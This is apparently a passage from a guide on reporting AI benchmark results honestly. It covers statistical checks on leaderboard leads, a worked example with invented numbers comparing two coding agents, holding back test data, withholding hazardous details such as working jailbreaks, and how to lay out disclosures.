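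The wording of a claim can also mislead readers about how broad a model's lead is. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared pairs of the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards, up to 190 pairs per leaderboard. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average led by more than a small amount relative to the variation between tasks, won on more than 60% of tasks, and kept its lead unless more than a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. Failing one of three checks is fairly easy, and a small lead can still be real. But the checks require no new runs, and they show whether a lead is broad or comes from a few tasks.

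### A bare comparison, rewritten

Suppose a leaderboard states, "Model A scores 62% and Model B 59% on an agent benchmark." Here is a version with conditions, all of them invented:

> We gave both models 200 bug-fixing tasks, 25 from each of eight Python projects, with three attempts per task. In harness H, with at most 100 steps and $3 per attempt, Model A succeeded in 62% of attempts and Model B in 59%. The difference is 3 points (95% interval −2.5 to 8.5 for similar tasks from these projects). In a second harness, B led by 3 points. Attempts in harness H cost an average of $1.24 for A and $0.59 for B. We did not test other languages, providers or time limits.

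The interval comes from comparing the models task by task. If the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of 0.40 across the 200 tasks, the standard error is 0.40/√200 = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 5.5 points, on either side of the estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, the evaluator would need about 1,400 such tasks.

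A's lead looks even weaker when the results are split by project. A succeeded in 18 more attempts than B, out of 600 each. The differences in the eight projects were +20, +5, +3, −1, −2, −2, −2 and −3 attempts. A's lead passes the first of Oh's checks, because the average gap is 0.29 times the standard deviation across projects. It fails the other two, because A won in only three of the eight projects and would fall behind B if the first project were removed.

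A company whose code resembles none of the eight projects should treat them as a sample of a wider set. With only eight differences to average, the 95% interval widens to between −5.6 and 11.6 points.

| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A succeeded more often than B in this test in harness H | Yes, by 372 attempts to 354 |
| A is better than B at similar tasks from these projects in harness H | Not established |
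| A is better than B whichever harness a company uses | No support, since B led in the second one |
| B is at most 10 points worse than A on similar tasks from these projects in harness H | Yes |
| B is at most 10 points worse than A on other Python projects | Not established |
| B costs about half as much per success in harness H | Yes, at about $1 against $2 |
| A is the better programmer | Not tested |

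The fuller statement does not support the conclusion most readers would have drawn from the leaderboard. But a company with similar projects can learn something more useful from it, which is that B might do slightly worse but costs half as much.

### What to withhold

Publishing all of a benchmark's questions can ruin it, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and high scores may then reflect memorization. AAIMES Network therefore recommends holding back part of the test data, but adds that holding back only a small part may help little, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar training material.

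Evaluators can publish useful results without releasing the questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service that tests models on hidden data with common scoring rules. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark with held-out data that the company Scale AI developed with a centre at NIST. Experts curated its 600 questions, reviewers with doctorates checked them, and the best models score about 67%. Readers can calculate a standard error of about 2 points from the score and the number of questions, but they cannot look for wrong answer keys, so someone independent should check a random sample of the questions.

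Some details could also help people cause harm. A report should not include the working prompt for a jailbreak or the answers to a test of weapons knowledge. AAIMES Network distinguishes three audiences. The public gets a description of the data and method, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under controls, and the developer gets the details needed to fix the problem. Under STREAM, the company gives the omitted details to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in its report. This works only if the third party is independent, so the report should also disclose the third party's ties to the company.

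A report can usually describe how strong an attack was without revealing how to carry it out. It can include the kind of attacker assumed, the hours and money spent, and the share of attempts that worked. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the safeguards withstood an expert's best effort or an afternoon of casual prompting.

### Cost and length

Companies often write these reports against a release deadline, and STREAM comes with a three-page template to save time. Most of the descriptive details take little work to report, because the evaluation software already records the model version, prompts and limits. Testing more conditions costs money. In the invented example, repeating all 1,200 attempts in the second harness would cost about $1,100 in model fees. A check on 50 tasks would cost about $275, but its interval would be about 11 points either side, so it could detect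 only large effects. For expensive agents, even that may cost too much, in which case the evaluator can write "not tested".

The more serious objection is that complete reports may bury readers. Someone choosing a coding assistant won't read forty pages of settings, and a company could comply with every requirement while hiding its worst result on page 38. The answer is to decide which details belong beside the headline figure:

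| Beside the headline figure | In the full report | For auditors only |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test, on which model and in which harness | Prompts, settings and machine limits | Unpublished questions and answers |
| The kind and number of tasks | The scorer, its version and its error rate | Working jailbreaks |
| The budget and number of attempts | How people took the test | Transcripts with hazardous content |
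| The interval for the score or difference | Every condition tried, with its result | Weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed |
| The condition most likely to reverse the conclusion, or that nobody tested it | Conflicts of interest and disagreements | |

Choosing the last entry in the first column requires judgment. In the example it is the harness, because changing it put B ahead. The memory limit can go in the full report if doubling it made no difference, but it belongs beside the score on a benchmark where agents often run out of memory. An evaluator who chooses after seeing the results may be tempted to pick a condition that doesn't weaken them, so it is better to name the conditions likely to matter before the first run and then report their effects, whatever they are.
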